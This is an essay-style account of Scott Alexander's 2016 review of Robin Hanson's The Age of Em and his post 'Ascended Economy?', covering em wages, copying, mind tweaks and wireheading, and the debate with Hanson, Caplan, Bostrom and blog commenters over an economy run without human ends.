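# Scott Alexander's review of The Age of Em, "Ascended Economy?" and the replies

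## The Age of Em and what Alexander made of it

*The Age of Em* (2016) is a book by Robin Hanson that forecasts a society in which software copies of human brains, which he calls "ems" (short for emulations), do most of the work. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who also has a master's degree in physics and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published one of the first long reviews of the book. His review began an exchange with Hanson about whether a society of ems is likely and whether it would be worth having. Economists and other bloggers soon raised their own objections to the book.

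Hanson and Alexander wrote for much the same audience. Alexander had been reading Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, since about 2008, and said that almost no writer had influenced him more. Readers of the rationalist forum LessWrong followed both, and Marginal Revolution's *Scott Alexander on Robin Hanson* (2016) brought the review to a large readership interested in economics.

Alexander posted the review, *Book Review*, on Slate Star Codex on 28 May 2016, four days before the hardback's publication date of 1 June. On 30 May he followed it there with *Ascended Economy?*, about an economy that has drifted out of human control and no longer serves human ends. (Both posts are dated in the archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong.) Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, *Alexander on Age of Em*, quotes the review but doesn't address the second post.

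### What an em is

An em is a computer model of one person's brain, built from a detailed scan and with the same cells and connections. If the model is accurate enough, it turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the original brain, so it thinks, remembers and works as that person would. Hanson expects ems within a century or so, once computers, scanners and models of brain cells are all good enough. He assumes that brains will still be too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them, so ems will stay recognisably human. He also assumes that artificial intelligence built from scratch will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. Alexander disputes that ems will come first.

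Alexander picks out three differences between ems and people. The first is that an em has no natural body. It doesn't need food or fall ill, and it can spend its whole life in virtual worlds where luxuries cost almost nothing. An em that does physical work can use a robot body, and fast ems suit tiny ones. Hanson estimates that the natural height for an em running at a thousand times human speed is about a millimetre.

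An em can also run at almost any speed. More hardware makes it faster, and the cost is roughly proportional to speed over a range of at least a million times above and below the human rate. Hanson takes a thousand times human speed as typical, which means an em lives through almost three years in one calendar day.

Anyone with spare hardware can copy an em. The copy starts with the original's memories, skills and habits, and the two diverge from there.

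### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

Most of the scenario's economics follows from the copying. In Alexander's example on Slate Star Codex, Google has a thousand openings for programmers. Instead of hiring a thousand people, it finds one very smart, very hard-working programmer and runs a thousand copies of her. If each copy at first earns far more than it costs to run, making more copies is profitable, but each new copy pushes programmers' wages down. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage has dropped close to the rent on the hardware. That rent is an em's subsistence, since an em that can't pay it stops running.

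If all the good programmers were copies of one woman, they could in principle act together to demand higher wages. The argument therefore depends on competition between copies of different people, though not very many. Hanson thinks that once a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs and a thousand useful "mind tweaks" are available, almost all wages will have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Mind tweaks are small changes made directly to an em's simulated brain, such as a drug-like boost to attention.

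Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer who reviewed the book, wondered whether copying oneself might become taboo among ems, much as teenage pregnancy is among humans. Hanson answered in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, on Overcoming Bias, that if the share of ems willing to copy freely were anything like the rate of teenage pregnancy, wages would still have to fall, because that minority could fill every job. He conceded that strong worldwide regulation of copying could prevent this, but said the surveillance it required would be hard to manage.

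Hanson calls the resulting wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued around 1800 that population tends to grow until it cancels any gain in income. On Hanson's account, most humans lived at this level before the industrial era, and almost all animals always have. Industrial societies escaped because their output grew faster than their populations. Ems can't escape this way, because they can be copied as quickly as files, so their population can grow almost immediately when wages are good.

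Alexander makes ems sound poorer than a factor of four implies when he writes of the "bare minimum" needed to rent hardware. Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the book on his blog, asked whether Hanson meant 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thought the difference mattered. Hanson admitted he had felt too unsure to estimate it. When pressed, he guessed that the typical em might have about two extra hours a day to spend as it liked, and would plausibly spend most of them vying for status, perhaps at work.

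### Life in the em economy

Alexander warned that any errors in his retelling of the book were probably his own. Hanson's chapter-by-chapter summary supports all but a few points of that retelling.

Most em work is done by what Hanson calls spurs, copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire by its close. Many spur tasks take about an hour, a figure Hanson bases on research into mental fatigue. Fatigue lowers a worker's performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, so workers must spend a tenth of the working day on breaks, with no more than an hour or two between them. Tasks short enough to fit between breaks suit spurs, because the copy never needs to rest. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer loses whatever the worker would have learned from the task.

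Alexander takes the idea further. A hospital could let an em surgeon have one good night's sleep and save a copy of the rested mind. The surgeon would operate until tired and finish the patient on the table. The hospital would then delete that em and start the rested copy on the next patient, and it could repeat this indefinitely. Or a firm could give one em a holiday every day and each morning make a thousand copies of it, who would work for twenty-four hours before being deleted. Every worker would remember a life of constant vacation, while 99.9% of the firm's ems were at work. The twenty-four hours are Alexander's exaggeration; Hanson guesses a working day of perhaps twelve. Both men expect that the ems who do such work won't think of deletion as death, but as something more like a part of themselves that they chose not to remember.

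All the copies of one person form a clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, whose members would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Ems trust their clans more than people trust their families, so clans borrow, bargain over wages and take part in politics as units. Alexander jokes about a bar where Elon Musk drinks with his friend Elon Musk, served by a bartender who is also Elon Musk. Hanson, however, writes in his summary that relationships are simpler when a social setting has only one em from each clan.

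Today's world economy doubles about every fifteen years. According to Ronald Bailey in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson's baseline is that the em economy doubles at least every month, which would multiply it about 4,000 times in one year and almost 17 million times in two. Reviewers have challenged that pace. Hanson gives two arguments for it. The first is that machine shops today take roughly one to three months to make machines equal in quantity and value to those they contain, and factories in an em economy can make workers as fast as they make machines. The second is that growth has sped up sharply before. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast as the hunting population before it. The step from 900 years to today's fifteen is another speed-up, of about 60 times.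 A further speed-up of between 60 and 250 times would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months.

Alexander makes a small mistake when he credits part of the growth to labour that runs a thousand times faster than people do. Hanson lists this among the myths about growth and says that faster minds alone should not raise the rate much. Alexander also uses the most extreme growth rate the book mentions, a doubling every day, when he describes what happens to human savings.

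Ordinary humans can no longer earn wages in this world, but whatever they own grows with the economy. Alexander imagines them as a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" that spends more on a cheeseburger than thousands of ems would need to live in luxury. Hanson is more restrained, expecting total human wealth to rise fast even as the human share of all wealth falls. He compares humans to today's retirees, whom people rarely kill or rob. The comparison applies only to people with something to invest, and Hanson advises readers to hold assets that don't depend on wages.

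Ems can retire too, on very little money. In one of Alexander's schemes, thousands of copies pool their savings, then all disappear except one chosen at random. In another, an em retires by slowing down. If renting enough hardware to run at human speed costs $100 a year, running at one-thousandth of that speed costs ten cents a year. An em with $10 in savings can earn that much from a bond paying 1%. It can live on the interest indefinitely, though it will experience only about one week every twenty years.

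But Alexander expects somebody to start a nuclear war and destroy the data centre within what feels to the retiree like a couple of minutes. Two minutes for the retiree are a day and a half in calendar time, and almost four years for an em running at the typical speed. Hanson makes a similar point without invoking nuclear war. He says slow retirement is very cheap, but the instability of em civilisation limits how long a retiree can expect to last.

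He expects the era to last a year or two. A typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years, long enough for a great deal of history, while Alexander's retiree would experience it as between nine and eighteen hours. Another era would then follow, perhaps one dominated by artificial intelligence that isn't copied from brains.

### Praise, and a doubt about forecasting

Alexander liked the book very much and couldn't think of another work of futurism of comparable depth and quality. He thought that, beyond its predictions, it would teach readers in a couple of days ideas that he had spent years absorbing from Hanson's blog. They would also learn a good deal about the present, since the book draws on research into subjects from the sizes of wars to the ages at which painters do their best work. He most admired how it challenged assumptions he had never examined. He wrote on Slate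 Star Codex that Hanson gives strong arguments, page after page, that our descendants might be poorer, shorter-lived and less open-minded than we are. He ended by complaining that the book might not be weird enough, and Hanson quotes that line along with the compliments on Age of Em, the book's website.

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson took all this as near-total agreement. He wrote that Alexander accepts pretty much every claim within the book's main focus, and differs only on how likely the scenario is and how much the resulting civilisation would be worth. That is somewhat generous to the book, because Alexander also feared that employers would drug and edit ems until little that was human remained, which is a prediction about the em world itself.

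Alexander also doubted that anyone can forecast in such detail. Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. (If the analysis is worthless when the assumptions fail, these figures are consistent with about a one-in-three chance that they hold.) As Fitch reminded him in an interview in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, the book puts the chance of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. Alexander granted that none of this was overconfident on its face, but he found it odd to go into such detail, as in the two pages on how people of the far future might swear.

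Hanson defends forecasting by pointing to past successes. The costs of batteries and solar cells follow predictable curves. A study of a thousand published technology forecasts found them clearly better than chance, even ten to twenty-five years ahead. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book, got population right, along with 80% of its predictions about computers and communications. Alexander objects that nearly all of these forecasts looked only ten to thirty years ahead, that most were simple numerical estimates, and that none described a whole society.

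The exception is an article from 1900 in which an engineer, John Watkins, described life a century later. Alexander went through its 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures across the world, but he also predicted strawberries as large as apples, the eradication of all animals and insects, and an English alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander thinks the missing letters show a flaw that Hanson shares. Watkins assumed that an efficient future would discard inefficient spelling, and Hanson often assumes that a competitive future will adopt the best institutions, including the prediction markets he has promoted for decades.

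Eight out of 28 is 29%, almost exactly the share of situations that Hanson hopes to inform if his assumptions hold. The two numbers measure different things, but they suggest that Hanson and Alexander disagreed less about the odds than about what to make of them. A forecast that is right three times in ten may well be worth having. But nobody reading Watkins in 1900 could have known that he would be right about cameras and wrong about strawberries.

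Kingsland raised a related worry when he asked whether a hunter-gatherer or a farmer could have predicted the industrial world. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that today's sciences explain the foraging and farming eras in some detail, so they evidently apply outside our own era. That is a fair reason to think economics will still work among ems, but weaker support for specific predictions, because a historian who explains medieval farming already knows how it turned out. As for the tally of Watkins's misses, in *Age of Em Criticism*, his Overcoming Bias round-up of early reviews, Hanson mentions Alexander's complaint that he overstates the record of past futurists but does not reply to it.

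## Whether a life of nothing but work has value

Most ems would work long hours for subsistence wages, yet Hanson doesn't regard their world as a dystopia. Alexander gives the reasons in his Slate Star Codex review. Virtual homes have no dirt or cockroaches, nobody goes hungry, petty crime has almost vanished and few ems lack a job. Ems with spare time have a huge choice of entertainment, and those with no spare time are mostly copies of people who love hard work and don't miss it.

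Hanson knows that many readers will dislike this future anyway. He advises them to look at it first as its typical residents would, considering what ems enjoy and take pride in and what they would say against our own era. He gave the same advice before the book came out, in *On Disowning Descendants*, on Overcoming Bias. He says parents who think of disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or working for a cigarette company should ask whether patriotism or dislike of smoking is a core value or just an opinion they picked up along the way. He wants people to take the same care over their distant descendants. But if they study those descendants closely and still want to disown them, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

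Alexander's answer concerns value drift, in which a society's values gradually change until its ancestors would no longer recognise them. He is infuriated by people who approve of all such change in advance. They reason that their ancestors were wrong to oppose racial equality and secularism, so whatever their descendants value must be better still. Alexander thinks they are only imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science-fiction story set in a pleasant future of starships and plenty, where rape is legal and people treat objections to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it. Alexander argues that approving of every future value except the offensive ones isn't open-minded.

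Alexander credits Hanson with describing a future that really does offend, but isn't sure Hanson deserves credit for not being upset by it. *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society engineered for contentment, also has low crime, ample food and full employment. Alexander admits that a utilitarian can hardly object to ems working eighteen hours a day when employers have selected people who are happy to do so. He doesn't claim his own values are more than "provincial and arbitrary", but they are his, and he would defend them whatever the consequences.

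Hanson's advice allows for this, since he accepts that someone might reject the em world and be true to their core values. Its weakness is instead that the employers who decide which people to copy also decide, in effect, what ems will say about their lives. An em's contentment is good evidence that it isn't suffering, but it can't persuade anyone who already doubts that contentment is enough.

### From stimulants to the reward switch

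Alexander then describes something worse than happy overwork. He starts by agreeing with Hanson that ems in a very competitive economy will tend to adopt mind tweaks that make them more productive. For example, Hanson suggests that ems might suppress sexual desire, since sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. The tweak would work like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch. Hanson calls this possible. Alexander replies that he could do it today with enough of the antidepressant Paxil, and he expects it about ten minutes into the em era.

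Employers would next suppress wandering thoughts. Stimulants such as Adderall already help people focus on the task in front of them, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An em has no body to damage, and a tweak could act on only one small region of its brain. If the mind went wrong anyway, the employer could reload it from a backup. Alexander concludes that employers would have no reason not to keep every worker on the drug. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and starts wondering about philosophy on the job. In Alexander's version, the firm would raise the em's dose rather than delete him.

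He also expects the tweaks to improve quickly. Brain research is slow today because it is hard to open a living brain without killing the patient, and because governments object to most reckless experiments. Em researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of one subject and restore any that died.

The last step is wireheading, which means stimulating a mind's reward system directly. Alexander was surprised that Hanson had written a book about emulated minds without using the word. He says questions about leisure would become irrelevant if ems controlled their own reward centres, but the situation would be very different if their bosses controlled them. Hanson expects little slavery among ems because the rule of law will probably be strong, slaves are less productive than free workers, and owning a worker saves little when a free one costs only subsistence wages. Alexander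 thinks having someone else control your reward centre is more abject than slavery. He also doesn't expect public disgust to stop employers from taking that control. On Hanson's account, if 99% of people found a practice horrifying, employers could copy the 1% who didn't mind.

Stimulants and reward control together would produce workers who never think, or want to think, about anything but the current task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such ems and what he calls the ascended economy, in which machines trade with each other without any human involvement. He places both on a single spectrum, where ems who have leisure are close to us and ems who have none are a little further away.

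### Unconscious, uninteresting or worthless

Alexander isn't sure what it would mean for these workers to be conscious, because "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". At the end of the review he adds that one could dismiss the ascended economy as "morally neutral", since its workers would either have no conscious thought or be "stably wireheaded". He conflates three claims: that the ems would not be conscious, that they would be conscious of nothing interesting, and that their lives would have no moral value.

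The tweaks he describes give little reason to think the ems would be unconscious. An em on simulated Adderall is still a simulation of a whole brain, and people who take Adderall are conscious. If an ordinary em has experiences, an em with less sexual desire and better concentration presumably does too. Employers would probably have to remove or replace large parts of the mind to get rid of consciousness.

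The claim that the ems' experience would be dull is easier to believe, at least if the drugs work as well as Alexander expects. But dull experience can still be pleasant or painful, and most people think that matters. Alexander half admits this when he says that liberal wireheading would make the em world a "lite version" of one converted to hedonium, meaning matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A utilitarian might well call that an excellent outcome. To conclude that such lives are worthless, Alexander needs the further premise that pleasure without love, curiosity or play counts for nothing. He doesn't argue for this premise, which is one of the provincial values he said he would defend.

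The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already distinguished these possibilities in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds start outsourcing their mental abilities. They rent arithmetic from one specialised module and language from another, and eventually hire an executive module to make their personal decisions. Minds that keep doing their own thinking are driven out by more efficient competitors. Eventually no conscious minds may be left, a result Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society". In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive drudgery, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He judges this world less harshly, describing it as radically impoverished.

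Bostrom returned to the uninhabited society in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called it "A Disneyland with no children". Alexander was partway through the book when he quoted the phrase in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), on Slate Star Codex. He argued that when minds in Malthusian competition can edit themselves and each other, everything that isn't maximally productive must go, including love, family, art and hobbies. He also called Hanson crazy for thinking such a future was not necessarily so bad, and wrote that he had told him so. Alexander offered one faint hope, that patterns of economic activity might begin to copy themselves, evolve and eventually think, much as patterns in Conway's Game of Life can be made to replicate. He warned readers that this part was "total crackpottery". His better-known essay *Meditations on Moloch* came out the same year.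 In *Superintelligence 18*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's book, a reader summarised the essay as arguing that people come under pressure to sacrifice values that depend on coordination. Alexander's 2016 review of *The Age of Em* added the discussion of pharmacology.

Alexander considers only unconscious or wireheaded workers, not miserable ones. Bostrom takes the possibility of misery seriously in a passage of *Superintelligence* that the blog Qualia Computing reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* Since the digital equivalent of drugs could set an em's mood, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood earned them the most. Surveys show that most people today are fairly happy (an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4), but Bostrom thinks that tells us little about minds whose happiness is adjustable. The most productive mood might be joyful eagerness, in which case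 the em economy could be close to paradise, or it might be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. He asks readers to imagine running up a steep treadmill with the next break, which is also death, 49 years away. Bostrom claims only that nobody knows which mood it would be, and if he is right, "morally neutral" is an optimistic guess.

### Hanson's defence of the wandering mind

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats the disagreement mainly as a difference in taste. He places people's values on a scale from forager to farmer, with foragers roughly corresponding to today's liberals, and puts Alexander towards the forager end. He says Alexander dislikes civilisation moving away from the ways of our forager ancestors and doesn't think larger numbers, more comfort and longer lives make up for it. According to Hanson, Alexander values leisure over work so strongly that he can't see people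 who focus on their work as human, conscious or morally valuable.

Hanson finds this ironic, because Alexander is one of the most productive people he knows. Alexander has a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays on many subjects. Hanson can't see how Alexander has much time for leisure, and doubts that drugs to suppress sex and daydreaming would make him more productive overall. He thinks many copies of Alexander would be in demand in an em economy, "pretty much just as he is". Hanson adds that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so he can't believe that most of us would find no value in ems who work as hard.

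Alexander objected to workers who can't think about anything except work, and never said that hard work makes a life worthless. He himself is a psychiatrist who goes home and writes about artificial intelligence, so he can think about things other than his job. Hanson and Alexander would presumably agree that copies of Alexander as he is now would live worthwhile lives. They disagree about whether those copies could keep their jobs when competing with copies of him on permanent stimulants.

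Hanson gives several arguments on that question. Breaks raise workers' output whether or not they are well motivated, so he thinks breaks are deeply built into how people work. Workers whose minds wander may notice hidden problems or opportunities. Workers who attend only to immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who are better at relationships and office politics, and love and sex help people form relationships. More generally, he argues that these traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so repairing and repurposing them makes more sense than starting from scratch.

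A commenter on Overcoming Bias traced the disagreement to two theories of intelligence. If intelligence is one simple algorithm and our quirks are just accidents of evolution, a view the commenter associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, then anyone who could edit a brain would remove the quirks. If the quirks are useful, as Hanson believes, removing them would be expensive. Alexander doesn't show that they are useless, but Hanson's evidence comes from humans with bodies and long careers, and what helped hunter-gatherers may not help an em. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom suggested that we joke, dance and write poetry partly to advertise qualities that others can't observe directly. Ems don't need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly.

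The argument from breaks is also weaker in Hanson's scenario than in an office today. Spurs do most em work, and a spur that lasts an hour never needs a rest. Only the em that the firm copies has to take breaks. Such a short-lived copy also has little use for office politics. Mind-wandering is a better example, since even a spur might notice something its employer had missed.

Hanson also says he is "not trying to offer any long term assurances", only that he can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era his book covers. But a typical em would experience even that short era as a millennium or more, which gives researchers plenty of time to improve the tweaks. Alexander's "ten minutes" is a joke, but even if he is wrong about the first century of em experience, he could be right about the rest.

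Another commenter on Overcoming Bias explained how a tweak might spread. Suppose an altered em does the same work as its rivals with 10% less processing power and pays 5% of its wages to the researchers who designed the change. If almost all of its wage goes on hardware, the em keeps about half the saving and can undercut its rivals. Its copies take over the industry, the researchers collect 5% of the industry's wages, and other researchers rush to find the next tweak. These numbers assume that wages are very close to subsistence. If wages were four times the cost of hardware, the upper end of Hanson's estimate, a 10% saving on hardware would be worth only 2.5% of the wage, so the researchers would have to charge less than that.

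The commenter has a good argument that cheaper ems will win, but it doesn't follow that cheaper ems will have less of an inner life. The saving might come from better software that leaves the em's thoughts unchanged. Readers had a similar argument in *Superintelligence 18*. One wrote that even poor ems would be free of pain, hunger and cold, and live in what we would call luxury. Another replied that ems who cared about their surroundings would lose out to ems who were indifferent to them. The answer was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. Competition removes only what costs something, so ems could keep a virtual beach, which costs almost nothing, but might lose the time to lie on it, because an afternoon off still costs an afternoon's hardware rent.

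### A rival forecast

All this is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that Alexander accepts the book's main forecast. Alexander expects ems to be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman", and no more capable of falling in love than a car is of eating hay. The book describes how ems fall in love, form clans and take holidays. If Alexander is right, they would do hardly any of this, and that is why he calls the book "probably wrong". Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, raised a similar objection on the economics site Econlib (2016). He wrote that if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

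Much of Hanson's reply to Alexander is about what makes workers productive, a factual question well within the book's subject. He is usually strict about separating facts from values. When Caplan complained that the book's attempts to reassure readers backfire, Hanson answered that it "isn't my job to make readers like the age of em". Caplan, writing on Econlib, called this a motte-and-bailey, a retreat from a bold claim to a safer one when challenged. He said that Hanson routinely presents the em era favourably, but when someone objects, says he is only describing it, then returns to advocacy a few days later. The charge is somewhat justified here, since Hanson's reply to Alexander ends by defending the value of work-focused ems, though he said at the start that he claims less expertise about value.

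### Bliss, wireheading and marks out of ten

Hanson's readers argued about whether a life of nothing but work would be so bad. One commenter on Overcoming Bias wrote that people are most fulfilled and most productive in "flow", the state of being completely absorbed in a task. If ems no longer needed rest, they could stay in flow all the time, which this commenter called a utopia. Another objected that feeling a single kind of fulfilment forever is a form of wireheading, and noted that people disagree about its value. A third said that the only people they knew who cared about nothing but flow were video gamers with impulse-control problems, "some of the most unhappy people you'll ever meet".

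The gamers don't prove much, because they may have been unhappy before they started playing, and a tweak could remove whatever makes them unhappy now. The comparison with wireheading is harder to dismiss. People value flow partly because of what they get absorbed in, such as a piece of music or a difficult proof. If an employer could induce flow in an em during any task, the em's absorption would no longer depend on what it was doing. Alexander and the utilitarians disagree about whether the em would have lost anything important.

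On 13 June 2016 Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of em as the book describes it, and the age of em if it ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson objected that his values were irrelevant to the quality of his book, but answered anyway. Because of the question about extinction, he took Caplan to be asking about the value of the entire future. He therefore gave a 2 to a future in which humans carry on without ems or any other AI until they die out naturally, rather than rating today's Earth. He gave reaching the em stage a 5, because it brings a decent chance of continuing further, and lowered that to 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later.

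Judging by these numbers, Hanson thinks very little of the future's value depends on biological humans. Reaching the em stage adds three points, thirty times the tenth of a point that human extinction takes away. Readers can't infer from the numbers how good he thinks an em's life is, because the 5 includes everything that might come afterwards.

Caplan said this was what he had feared. He wrote on Econlib that if robots wiped out mankind, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" when the total value of the future is huge. He added that Caplan's horror makes sense only to someone who thinks that creatures must contain plenty of atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen) to be conscious or to matter morally. The joke is good but not quite fair, since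 a person can doubt that a computer program feels anything without believing that consciousness requires oxygen.

Alexander doesn't object to silicon minds as such. But once employers have finished reshaping the ems for work, the only beings he is confident would have moral value are the humans living off their investments at the edges of the economy. Human extinction in that future would take away nearly everything he cares about, rather than just a tenth of a point.

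## An economy that no longer serves people

Alexander sees ems who can think only about work as a step towards an economy that doesn't need people at all. He explains this "ascended economy" using the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes technology can improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a really big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make money, but everyone connected with it wants the money or the batteries for some other reason.

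In *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex, the company then replaces these people one by one. A genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the best, replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits, so ordinary shareholders would welcome it. Then a venture capital fund controlled by an algorithm takes ownership of the company. The mother disappears too, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials.

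Finally, Alexander imagines an entire economy in which algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that sell only to each other. The companies build mines, railways and factories, and perhaps conquer other planets. The economy would show every sign of growth, but nobody would be better off. He compares it to strategy games in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territories with more resources.

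Alexander calls a company with robot workers and robot owners an "ascended corporation", and in 2016 he thought the technology for one was starting to appear. The DAO, a leaderless investment fund, allocated money according to its members' votes. It ran on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform that can also execute contracts automatically. If somebody combined such a fund with a good machine-learning investor, people could send it money and get more back without a human making any of the decisions. It might beat hedge funds, because it would have no managers taking a cut.

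### What Alexander took from Nick Land

The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land. *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, by The Dangerous Maybe, presents the claim in its title as Land's central thesis. On Alexander's reading, Land expects the economy itself to acquire something like agency, until growth is civilisation's only purpose. Alexander warns in both posts that he may have misread Land. In the second, he says Land "inspired" the post, and puts the word in quotation marks because he wants neither to credit Land fully nor to leave him out.

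Alexander regards a maximally efficient economy as a dystopia. In his review on Slate Star Codex, he writes that Land doesn't, and that Land seems to confuse such an economy with God. A commenter on "Ascended Economy?", hypnosifl, suggested that they may differ because Land rejects the "orthogonality" of intelligence and goals, the view that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still pursue any goal, however dull. If Land is right, a sufficiently intelligent economy would develop purposes of its own. Alexander, who calls the ascended economy "utterly pointless", assumes that it would go on making batteries for trucks.

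The review presents this economy as "the natural end of the economic system". Alexander argues there that the system needs humans only as workers, investors and consumers. Robots may be more efficient workers, algorithmic traders are already pushing out human investors, and most consumers are already companies, governments and other organisations. Since every replacement makes the system more efficient, it ends with no humans left. (A few pages later, the review has humans living comfortably on their investments.)

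This argument applies much better to workers than to consumers. A company that replaces a worker with a cheaper robot saves money, but it saves nothing by losing a customer. Companies buy a great deal from each other, but mostly to make things that people will eventually want. A lithium mine may never sell to motorists, but it would lose business if they gave up electric cars.

Two days later Alexander wrote that many readers had "rightly questioned" the idea and that he had probably gone too far. His new version of the battery story leaves out the line about no humans being left. He had earlier called humans dropping out of the economy the natural end, but he now says he can see it happening only by accident.

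Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias quotes the "natural end" passage but doesn't discuss whether companies could keep trading with no human customers. Neither he nor Land seems to have answered the second post, though its readers responded in nearly 400 comments.

### Steel and mining robots

Alexander's simplest model of an economy without people has only two companies. One makes mining robots out of steel and sells them for money, or for steel if it is cheap enough. The other uses mining robots to produce steel and sells it for money, or for robots if they are cheap enough. The two companies could trade with each other indefinitely and fill the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anyone else wanted either.

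An example with made-up numbers, which aren't Alexander's, shows how fast this could go. Suppose a robot takes one tonne of steel to build and mines enough iron ore to make three tonnes before it wears out. Each robot then provides the steel for three more, so after twenty generations one robot has become about 3.5 billion.

Several commenters on Slate Star Codex doubted that real companies would behave like this. Leonard suggested treating the pair as a single company, so that the steel and robots they exchange are internal transfers and the only income comes from sales to everybody else. As production grew rapidly, the price of both goods would collapse, so investors would put their money elsewhere. HeelBearCub pointed out that neither company is trying to make a profit, because Alexander has given them the goal of producing more steel and robots instead. RCF asked whether a paperclip maximiser,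 a hypothetical AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into them, isn't just a loop with one member.

These are good reasons to think that profit-seeking wouldn't create the loop, but weaker reasons to think that an existing loop would stop, because two companies that accept payment in steel and robots don't need investors. The companies would still need land, ore and energy, which other people would also want.

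Alexander concedes that nobody would have a reason to build such a loop, and he isn't sure that something as complex as an economy could fall into one. But he notes that it might only have to happen once. His real-life example is a pair of bidding algorithms that accidentally pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. That loop only needed two programs to change a price, though, and people would easily notice one that dug mines.

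The commenter onyomi argued that owners who saw their algorithms trading in circles would stop them. Another commenter, Luke, wrote that if the loop somehow had no owner, rival companies would rush to seize it, as they would an abandoned gold mine that was still producing gold. Psmith replied that a system able to run by itself for months would have to cope with landslides, viruses and thieves after its copper wire, so it might also be good at resisting a takeover. But it would have to become that capable before anyone took it over, and FacelessCraven thought it would be an obvious threat long before then.

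### Customers

Alexander's main reason for expecting the economy to keep serving people is historical. The economy started with people and no companies. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on. However long the chain becomes, each company exists because somebody further down the chain wants what it makes.

He worries, though, that if a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it ultimately serves, and each is slightly out of line with the purpose of the layer below, the hundredth could be badly out of line. He gives no figures, but if each layer preserved 99% of the purpose of the one below it, about 37% would remain after a hundred layers. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. At 99.9% per layer, about 90% would remain, and at 95%, less than 1% would.

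The calculation also assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. Customers normally refuse to pay for things they don't want, which pulls each layer back towards the one below. This correction may have failed in Alexander's example, where investors were considering spending millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, to profit from the time light takes to travel between the two markets. He couldn't tell which human need that served. One reader recommended a series of posts by Chris Stucchio on the value of high-frequency trading. Another read them and concluded that Stucchio would probably agree with Alexander about the ultra-fast connections.

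The most direct objection to Alexander's story came from the commenter Graeme, who wrote that a company can replace its managers and investors with machines but can't replace the consumer, because there are seven billion of us. He added that even if nearly everyone became economically obsolete, a few million extremely rich people would still own the first AIs, and the economy could change only as fast as they put machines in charge. MugaSofer answered that an ascended economy does have consumers, since one part of it uses what another part makes.

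Graeme is right that someone with money has to want something at the start. But demand depends on having money to spend, so seven billion people without any would have almost no influence on what companies make. Mark Lu thought that ownership might end up with 0.001% of humanity, about 70,000 people. The economy would then still serve its human owners, but almost nobody else.

Alexander also finds it hard to see what all the production would be for if the economy spread across the galaxy while the population stayed at a few billion. He imagines the rich ordering glacier water from Pluto. The commenter blacktrance saw nothing wasteful in this, because people would be getting what they wanted with their own wealth. That is a reasonable defence of buying the water, but it doesn't help anyone who can't afford to.

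Onyomi argued that people shut out of the rich economy could always trade among themselves, as they do now. Other commenters replied that this would work only if those people still had land and resources, which the rich and their robots might have taken.

### Owners

Alexander's second reason for optimism is that humans should be the "stockholders of last resort". People have to invest in the first company, so even if that company invests in others, which invest in still others, the profits should eventually reach a person. He adds, in brackets, "is this right?"

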